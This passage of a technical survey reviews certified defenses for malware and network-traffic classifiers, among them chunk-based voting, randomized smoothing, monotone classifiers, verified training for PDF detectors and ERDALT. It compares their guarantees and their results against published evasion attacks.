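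The method shows the base classifier one continuous stretch of the file at a time instead of a random selection of bytes. Suppose an attacker overwrites 10,000 consecutive bytes in a file of 1 million. If each copy shows 1,000 bytes chosen at random, more than 99.9% of the copies contain at least one altered byte, so no certificate is possible. If the defender instead cuts the file into 1,000 chunks of 1,000 bytes, the altered block touches at most 11 of them. The detector can also classify every chunk, so the vote needs no random sampling and the certificate holds with certainty.

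### How many votes one block can change

The defender cuts the file into chunks of *z* bytes, classifies each chunk separately and returns the most common label, with ties counting as malicious. A block of *p* consecutive bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the block may start partway through a chunk. The proof assumes the worst, which is that every chunk the block touches changes its vote. Each changed vote shrinks the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If n_m chunks vote malicious and n_b vote benign, the "malicious" label is therefore safe against overwriting when

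n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ

An attacker who overwrites 2,000 consecutive bytes in a file of 20 chunks, each 1,000 bytes long, changes at most three chunks. If the chunks vote 13 to 7 for malicious, the attack can reduce that to 10 to 10 at worst, and a tie counts as malicious, so the file gets a certificate. A file with a 12 to 8 vote gets no certificate, because the attack could change the vote to 9 to 11.

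Inserting a block is less damaging because it adds benign votes without removing malicious ones. Gibert and colleagues therefore require a lead of only Δ for insertions. If the vote is 12 to 8, for example, malicious still wins 12 to 11 after three benign votes are added. But the required lead is slightly too small if the insertion also alters an existing chunk, such as the header that lists the file's sections. That chunk's vote can change from malicious to benign, so the lead must be at least one vote larger.

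The argument for insertions also requires the original chunks to stay the same, but an insertion normally shifts the contents of all later chunks. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size before they cut the file into chunks. Their guarantee covers content added between sections, in new sections, or at the end of a section or the file, but not content inserted in the middle of a section.

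### Accuracy and certified block size

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides MalConv's 2-megabyte input into a fixed number of windows. The table shows the results on recent Windows programs. The last column gives certified accuracy against one overwritten block up to about one window long.

| Windows | Length of each | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
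| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | 2,048 KB | 98.6% | – |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

These blocks are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the 137 bytes that random deletion typically certifies, but about half or more of the files get no certificate. Small files are probably one reason. Windows that contain only padding do not vote, and a certificate against one block requires a lead of at least four votes. With eight windows, only files larger than 768 KB have at least four that can vote.

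These figures are accuracies, not true positive rates at a 0.1% false positive rate. The false positive rate can also vary greatly with the choice of benign files. Saha and colleagues found that a MalConv model with 98.9% accuracy on an older collection wrongly flagged 12.2% of the newer benign programs they had gathered from download sites.

Gibert and colleagues fix the length of the chunks instead of their number, so even a fairly small file has many votes. They tested files of up to 1 megabyte. With 512-byte chunks, their version of MalConv classified 96.1% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary version. The next table shows its certified accuracy against a single inserted block, with the block's size given as a share of the original file's size.

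| Size of the block | Overwritten | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | – | 65.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

For a 250-kilobyte program, 10% is 25 kilobytes. The certificates disappear when the attacker overwrites 50% of the file or inserts 100% of its original size, because the attacker then controls at least half of the votes, however good the base classifier is. Smaller chunks generally gave higher certified accuracy, because a short file cut into large chunks has few votes. A 10,000-byte file cut into 4,096-byte chunks has only three votes, so an attacker who flips two of them can change the result.

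### Results against published attacks

Saha and colleagues attacked each detector with 200 malicious files that it had classified correctly. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The attacker sees only the detector's labels in the last row and knows the base classifier completely in the others.

| Attack | Ordinary MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 24 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
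| Appended bytes | 82.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Altered gaps between sections | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Extended header | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Moved code | 89.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| In-place rewriting | 18.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Added benign sections | 24.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Extending the header remained effective against the detectors with few windows. Saha and colleagues suggest this is because the attack shifts the bytes in all later windows. Their stated threat model includes inserted bytes, but without a padding step like that of Gibert and colleagues, the vote count gives no guarantee against an insertion that shifts the rest of the file.

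The very low rates for 24 windows probably overstate the defense's robustness. The attacks targeted the base classifier, not the vote. Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately alters every window, which they consider difficult but feasible.

Gibert and colleagues tested versions of MalConv on 500 malicious files altered by attackers who could see the detector's scores. The table shows how many of these files each version still caught. The last column gives the share that the certificate guarantees will be caught for additions of the size used.

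| Attack | Ordinary | Random deletion | Chunk vote | Chunk vote, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes appended or placed in gaps | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Added benign sections | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Extended sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

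The chunk vote did best in every row with an attack, but the comparison with random deletion is unreliable. Gibert and colleagues report removing each byte with 3% probability, whereas Huang and colleagues removed 97% of bytes when they attacked their own detector. A 3% rate is too low to certify even one changed byte under the formula for random deletion.

The amount of added content was also limited. When Gibert and colleagues added benign code at least as large as the original file, detection fell sharply. This is a serious weakness because the benign sections that Huang and colleagues added in their tests were typically much larger than the original program.

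### Attacks that change many places

Huang and colleagues object that malware evasion research does not usually assume the attacker stays within one block, and that many published attacks break this assumption. They also criticize DRSM for cutting or padding every file to a fixed length.

In *DRSM*, Saha and colleagues partly concede the objection. They place moved code and in-place rewriting outside their threat model, and altered gaps and extended headers only partly inside it. They respond with test results, and suggest that scattered changes affect a chunk vote less because each window receives only a few of them. This may explain why attacks that moved code succeeded less often, but it gives no guarantee.

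Gibert and colleagues extend the proof to several blocks by adding up the chunks that each block can touch:

Δ = Σ ( ⌈pᵢ/z⌉ + 1 )

where pᵢ is the size of block *i*. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of blocks grows. A 250,000-byte file has 489 chunks of 512 bytes. Overwriting 1,000 bytes in one block affects at most three chunks, so a lead of 6 votes is enough. Overwriting the same number of bytes in 100 places, 10 bytes at a time, counts as 200 chunks and requires a lead of 400. With 123 such places, no vote could be large enough.

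By contrast, random deletion's certificate for 137 bytes holds even if the changed bytes are in 137 different places, but not if the attacker adds 1,000 bytes in one place. Neither guarantee covers code-moving attacks, because they change many places and typically thousands of bytes.

### What a single chunk cannot show

A detector that sees the whole file can learn how the headers, section table, lists of imported and exported functions, and code relate to one another. Gibert and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on single chunks cannot learn these patterns, so its accuracy on a single chunk is lower. Voting across many chunks recovers much of the lost accuracy.

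The loss can also be useful, because a chunk classifier has less opportunity to rely on accidental header features that have little to do with malicious behaviour, as ordinary raw-byte detectors often do. An analyst can also use its separate votes to see which parts of a file look suspicious. The method is fairly fast, too. On an ordinary processor, the chunk version of MalConv took 0.054 seconds per file, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary version and 0.274 for random deletion with only 20 copies.

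Smaller windows make each vote less reliable. Saha and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 98.2% with four windows to 90.2% with 24, because a small window is less likely to contain enough signs of malware. They also note that every window's vote counts equally, although headers usually reveal more than data. A large program with a small malicious component could therefore pass as benign without any attack on the model. If the component fills two of 20 windows and the others look harmless, the vote is 18 to 2 for benign.

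### Smoothing computed features

Many detectors read computed features instead of bytes. Giri and colleagues smooth the 2,381 features that EMBER's software computes from a Windows program:

1. Divide the features into groups of about 50 related ones.
2. For each random copy, set all features in a randomly chosen 20% of the groups to zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features.
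4. Classify 50 copies with decision trees and take the majority label.
5. Compute a lower bound *p* on that label's true share of the votes, with 99.9% confidence, and return the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

In their example, 90 of 100 copies receive the label "malicious", which gives a lower bound of about 0.78 and a radius of 0.23. With 50 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.3.

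Giri and colleagues interpret this radius as a guarantee against every change of l2 norm below R to the feature vector. But the formula comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose proof requires independent Gaussian noise on every entry. Giri and colleagues add no noise to most features and don't prove that the formula still holds.

A simple example shows that it does not. Suppose the base classifier labels a file malicious if one feature is at most 0.500, and a file has exactly that value. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies and zero in 20%. In the remaining 8% it receives noise, which leaves it at or below the threshold half the time. The classifier therefore labels about 96% of the copies malicious, and for 48 votes out of 50 the formula gives a radius of about 0.23. Yet raising the feature by 0.001, to 0.501, turns all the unchanged copies benign, which reduces the malicious share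 to about 24% and reverses the label.

The vote therefore shows only that the label is stable under this random noise. An attacker might still find a small change that alters the label.

Even from a valid certificate of this kind, a defender would learn little about edits to a program. One of EMBER's features is the file's size in bytes. Unless the defender rescales this feature, appending a single byte moves the vector by at least 1, well outside a ball of radius 0.3. Rescaling lets the ball cover larger additions, but its radius still does not measure the attacker's effort.

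The experiments do not provide strong evidence of robustness either. Giri and colleagues altered malware with a tool that rewrites machine code without changing what the program does. The undefended model still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed model caught 99.86%, so there was almost no room for smoothing to help. The two models differed widely only when the researchers also disturbed the feature vectors at random. With 40% of the groups affected, the undefended model caught 84.1% and the smoothed model 99.6%. But the smoothed model had trained on very similar disturbances, and those in the test were not chosen by an attacker to mislead it.

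Giri and colleagues describe a related detector for PDF files, CertRob, which Gao and Yan introduced in 2024. It constrains the smoothing according to the features and identifies the most important features using Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among its inputs.

### Network traffic

Noise makes more sense for network traffic than for program bytes because packet sizes and the delays between packets are real quantities, so a delay of 11 milliseconds is close to one of 10. Noise is still difficult to apply because, as with the computed features of files, quantities such as a connection's duration and packet count have very different scales.

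*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a function that reshapes standard random noise separately for each feature. The training adjusts both the relative amounts of noise and the overall scale so that the noisy samples gather near the boundary where the classifier changes its answer. As in ordinary smoothing, the classifier then labels many noisy copies of an input, and the vote determines a certified region, which can extend further for some features than for others.

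Wang and colleagues describe the region by the largest change it allows in each feature, and summarize its size by averaging these limits. The average is easy to misread, because an attacker cannot necessarily make all the changes at once and stay inside the region. For example, an l2 ball of radius 1 allows a change of 1 in any single feature, but not in two features at once.

They tested the method on three systems. Kitsune learns what normal traffic looks like and reports deviations, CADE detects kinds of traffic absent from its training data, and ACID sorts malicious traffic into known classes. On all three, the new noise gave larger guarantees than the methods they compared it with. The method also took 99% less time on average than methods that examine the whole neural network exactly.

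However, this noise is matched to the data and the classifier rather than to the attacker. A large certified radius for a feature means that the classifier tolerates changes up to that size, but attackers may be able to make larger ones. The certificate also covers feature vectors rather than the traffic itself. An attacker who sends extra packets may change the packet count, the duration and the average packet size together, which may move the feature vector outside the certified region.

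*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses an attacker who can pad packets, delay them, or insert dummy packets. Padding and delays increase numeric values, while a dummy packet changes the length of the sequence. The smoothing method accounts for both kinds of change when it generates random copies, and the certificate covers combinations of the two. Noise on sizes and delays alone would not cover inserted packets, for much the same reason that Gaussian noise does not cover inserted bytes.

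Yan and colleagues tested six traffic classifiers, some using summary statistics and others packet sequences or raw bytes, against three published attacks that combine these changes. They report much stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS or random deletion gave, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 paper, applies traffic-aware smoothing to detectors built on language models.

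Yan and colleagues also combine their certified classifier with an anomaly detector, which looks for traffic that differs from normal traffic. An attacker who makes small changes stays within the range where the classifier is robust, while one who makes large changes is more likely to trigger the anomaly detector. Large changes are therefore risky for this attacker, but not for malware authors who add unused content to a file. However, the anomaly detector has no certificate, and any false alarms it raises add to those of the classifier.

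## Guarantees based on which changes are possible

A certificate with a radius covers only changes up to a certain size. Gimenez and colleagues consider the size of a change insignificant, so they drop this limit. They ask only which kinds of change an attacker can make, and require the detector's verdict to stay the same after any number of them.

### Robustness to a list of transformations

Let M be the list of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding a section or an imported function. A detector is robust if, for every program P and every program P′ that some sequence of transformations in M can produce from it,

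f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

Here φ computes a program's features, f turns them into a score, and τ is the threshold at which the detector flags a file. Under this definition, no sequence of allowed transformations, however long, can change a file's verdict from "malicious" to "benign". Transformations may still change a verdict from "benign" to "malicious", but few attackers want that.

A detector could meet this definition by using only features that the attacker cannot change. Gimenez and colleagues consider this impractical because attackers can alter almost every static feature by adding useless content. But adding content moves many features in only one direction. A detector can therefore use features that the attacker can raise but not lower, together with a monotone classifier, whose maliciousness score cannot fall when a feature value rises.

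Suppose a detector has two features, the number of sections *s* and the number of imported functions *i*, and the attacker can add to both but remove neither. An ordinary detector may have learned that benign programs import more functions, so its score is 0.4*s* − 0.02*i* and it flags files that score at least 1. A malicious file with 5 sections and 40 imports scores 1.2. After the attacker adds 20 unused imports, it scores 0.8 and passes as benign. A monotone detector might use 0.2*s* + 0.01*i* instead. The same change then raises the file's score from 1.4 to 1.6, and adding more imports would only raise it further.

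The features must also behave as assumed, and Gimenez and colleagues point out that byte histograms don't. For example, if zeros make up 10% of a file, doubling its length with other bytes reduces the share of zeros to 5%.

They also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. The simplest such feature is the robust detector's own verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No allowed transformation can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and flagging every file with a 1 is a monotone rule. Requiring monotonicity therefore rules out no robust detector in principle. But the proof starts from a detector that is already robust, so it does not help a defender find the right features.

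### Choosing features that can only rise

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a monotone detector for Windows malware. They examined 13 categories of yes/no features, some of which came from running the programs in a sandbox, and kept eight after redesigning several features.

| Information | What an attacker can easily do | How the detector uses it |
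|---|---|---|
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it, but not obtain one | 1 if the signature is missing |
| Packing tool | Start using one, or switch to another | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Imported libraries | Add more, or change how the program loads them | 1 if the program loads the library in any way |
| Network addresses | Change them freely | Not used |

The researchers used a collection of 1.1 million programs, training on older scans and testing on newer ones. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false positive rate, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at a 0.9% rate. They describe this loss of about 13 percentage points as the trade-off for security. The comparison does not separate the effect of dropping features from that of the monotone constraint. They also ran no attacks, so the case for robustness rests on their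 analysis of the features.

A combined detector, which flags a file if either model flags it, recovered most of the loss. One version caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Its monotone part caught 56%, and no allowed change can undo those detections. Attackers might still be able to modify the other 17% to evade detection.

Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 and ran monotone models alongside ordinary ones in Microsoft Defender. The monotone models caught less malware overall, but they caught some that attackers had padded with harmless-looking features. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught.

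Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures because some attackers obtain valid certificates by impersonating registered businesses. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a trusted signature. Their list of well-known signers would exclude most fraudulent certificates, but not one stolen from a company on the list. The guarantee fails if an attacker has such a certificate.

### Making the whole detector monotone

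The constraint has to cover every step from the program to the score. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) allowed no negative weights in MalConv, and the share of files that evaded it through appended content fell from 95.4% to 0.6%, but later attacks succeeded more often. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the weakness to MalConv's byte embeddings, which keep the network from being monotone even when the embedding weights are also restricted.

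*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android detector that avoids this problem. MalSets uses a general text encoder to turn each string that DREBIN's software extracts from an app into a vector. It processes each vector separately, then keeps only the largest value in each position across all the vectors. An added string can raise these maxima but never lower them, so only the last layer needs a monotone constraint. The detector can also use strings that first appeared after its training.

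The researchers trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps up to the end of 2024. Five attacks that add benign code never evaded any of the monotone detectors, even with as many as 100 pieces of code added to an app. The attacks used recorded data on how each piece changes the features instead of building every altered app.

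MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the constraint, a relative loss of 20.2%. Three older designs lost 22.8%, 37.2% and 64.9% when the constraint was added.

Much of this loss is unavoidable with a given set of features. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it used all strings.

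This guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features. For example, packing a program may lower feature values that normally only rise. Herzog and colleagues exclude such changes from their threat model.

### Verified training for PDF files

Some guarantees also cover deletions. A PDF's contents form a tree. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the distance between two files by counting how many branches directly below the root differ, regardless of how much changes within each branch. Adding pages to a document changes one branch, although it can switch on up to 1,195 of the detector's 3,514 features.

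They trained neural networks with the min-max formula from adversarial training. Instead of approximating the inner maximum with an attack, verified training calculates an upper bound on it:

1. For each malicious file, give every feature the range of values that the allowed changes could produce. If the attacker may insert content into a branch, for example, each absent feature there can be 0 or 1.
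2. Pass these ranges through the network to get a range that contains every possible output.
3. Calculate the loss for the worst output in that range, and train the network to reduce it together with the ordinary loss.

If even the worst output means "malicious", no allowed change to the file can evade the detector. The table gives the share of malicious test files for which this is proven. "One branch" means the attacker can choose any single branch and make any insertions or any deletions there.

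| Detector | False positive rate | Insertions, one branch | Deletions, one branch | Insertions, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.15% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 99.0% |
| Verified for one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Verified for one and all branches | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

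Despite its zeros, the adversarially trained network caught 84.6% of the files when Chen and colleagues attacked it with insertions in one branch. A file may be safe without having a proof, because the calculated ranges include some outputs that no real change can produce.

The monotone detector had almost complete protection against insertions but very little against deletions. An attack that combined deletions with moving the malicious content within the document evaded it on every file by changing at most about ten features. The network verified for one branch was much harder to evade. An attack tailored to it had to change at least 263 features to succeed on even one file.

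Even so, a search with no limit on changes eventually evaded this network on every file the researchers attacked. The network's false positive rate was eight times that of the ordinary network and well above the 0.1% that production systems aim for. Chen and colleagues found that the network verified for one and all branches resisted better, still catching 44% of the files after a three-week attack, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms as the network verified for one branch.

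### Properties that hold for every input

These PDF proofs apply to individual files, so a new malicious file may not have one. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train classifiers with guarantees that hold for all possible inputs. One guaranteed property is monotonicity. Another is that if a detector is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing specified features that are easy to alter cannot make the verdict benign. This second property covers both increases and decreases in those features, while monotonicity covers changes in only one direction.

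The method alternates between training a model and using a solver to search for any two inputs that violate a property. In one example, a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency gives a site with three background threads a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. The method adds a rule against this violation, retrains the model and checks it again, repeating until the solver proves that no violation exists.

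The researchers also used prices to decide which changes attackers can afford. On an underground forum, Twitter accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, while accounts with longer names cost $298. So they required the spam score to rise, or at least not fall, with the length of the name, so that an attacker would have to buy a more expensive account to lower the score. Prices are better evidence than intuition, but they can change.

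A Twitter spam detector with five guaranteed properties had a true positive rate 5.4% lower than an ordinary model and a false positive rate 0.1% higher. Adversarial training did not provide such guarantees, and the researchers found violations in most of the models trained on attacks against these properties. But the verified models were small sets of rules with at most 25 input features, while malware detectors use thousands. Training a verified Twitter account detector typically took 29 hours, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model.

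### Learning the allowed changes from attacks

A defender may not know which features can only rise. Gimenez and colleagues developed ERDALT to learn this from examples of altered malware. For each example, they subtract the original file's features from the altered file's features. The resulting perturbation vector shows how the transformation changed each feature.

ERDALT combines the original features into new ones with a linear layer, then classifies the file with a monotone network. Training penalizes the linear layer whenever a known perturbation vector would lower one of the new features. For example, when an attacker swaps a system call for an equivalent one, one call count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so the linear layer can use the sum as a new feature.

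Because the first layer is linear, the effects of successive transformations add up, so if no single transformation lowers a new feature, no sequence of them does either. Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is robust if there are finitely many possible perturbation vectors, training covers all of them, and none of them lowers a new feature computed by the linear layer.

Real features don't fit these conditions well. Appending 1,000 zero bytes to a 10,000-byte file that has none raises their share to 9.1%, but appending them to a million-byte file that has none raises it to only 0.1%. The same transformation can thus produce different perturbation vectors in different files. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

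### The 2025 experiments

Gimenez and colleagues compared detectors on EMBER's features and on 40 features they picked by hand because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce. These included the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. In the table, robustness is the share of these files for which all eight attacks failed. ROC AUC measures how well a detector ranks malicious files above benign ones, from 50% for guessing to 100% for a perfect ranking.

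| Detector | Features | ROC AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 hand-picked | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 hand-picked | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
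| Random forest with adversarial training | EMBER | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Random forest with selected features | EMBER | 95.2% | 100% |

On the hand-picked features, the monotone constraint lowered ROC AUC by about 21 points with no measurable gain in robustness, because the attacks never evaded the ordinary network either. The constraint protects against stronger attacks that use only the allowed changes, but this experiment did not test such attacks. Even if all 200 of 200 attacks fail, the true evasion rate could still be about 1.5%.

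On EMBER's features, monotonicity alone made the network easier to evade, likely because attackers can lower many of these features, and in a monotone network a lower value can never raise the score. ERDALT's linear layer corrected much of this. The linear layer reached 91.0% robustness without the monotone constraint, and adding the constraint raised that to 96.0%, while ROC AUC fell from 94.3% to 93.0%.

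A simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. It discarded every feature whose value had decreased in any of the attack examples and trained a random forest on the rest. A random forest is not monotone, so its robustness is not guaranteed. But monotone decision trees trained on the same features also reached 100% robustness, with a ROC AUC of 86.7%.

ROC AUC covers all thresholds, so none of these figures shows how much malware a detector would catch at a 0.1% false positive rate.

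### How this differs from adversarial training

ERDALT and adversarial training each learned from 1,033 attack examples, and neither can be expected to resist a kind of change missing from its examples. Their robustness was about the same, since a difference of one percentage point is two files out of 200. With adversarial training, ROC AUC rose from 96.2% to 97.6% for random forests and from 97.5% to 97.6% for gradient-boosted trees.

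Adversarial training uses attack examples to teach a model to classify those particular altered files correctly. The model can still treat some features as evidence that a file is benign, which helps accuracy but lets an attacker add those features to a malicious file. ERDALT uses the examples to restrict the model so that repeating or combining known changes should not help the attacker. A monotone detector with hand-picked features needs no attack examples, but it needs an expert to judge correctly what attackers can change.

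The difference between monotone and adversarially trained detectors matters most when an attacker adds benign code that was left out of training. Such code defeated the adversarially trained detectors in *REPLICANT*. A monotone detector's guarantee holds whether or not the defender has seen the added code, as long as the attacker only adds features.

Herzog and colleagues also tested detectors whose monthly updates included attacked apps, which is similar to adversarial training. These updates cut the strongest attack's success rate against the unconstrained version of MalSets from 96.5% to 24.5%. The unconstrained version's F1 score was then 36.7%, close to the monotone version's 38.4%. But when the attacker kept altering apps until the detector was confident enough not to send them to an analyst for labelling, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell to 30.3%, while the monotone version's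 stayed at 38.4%.
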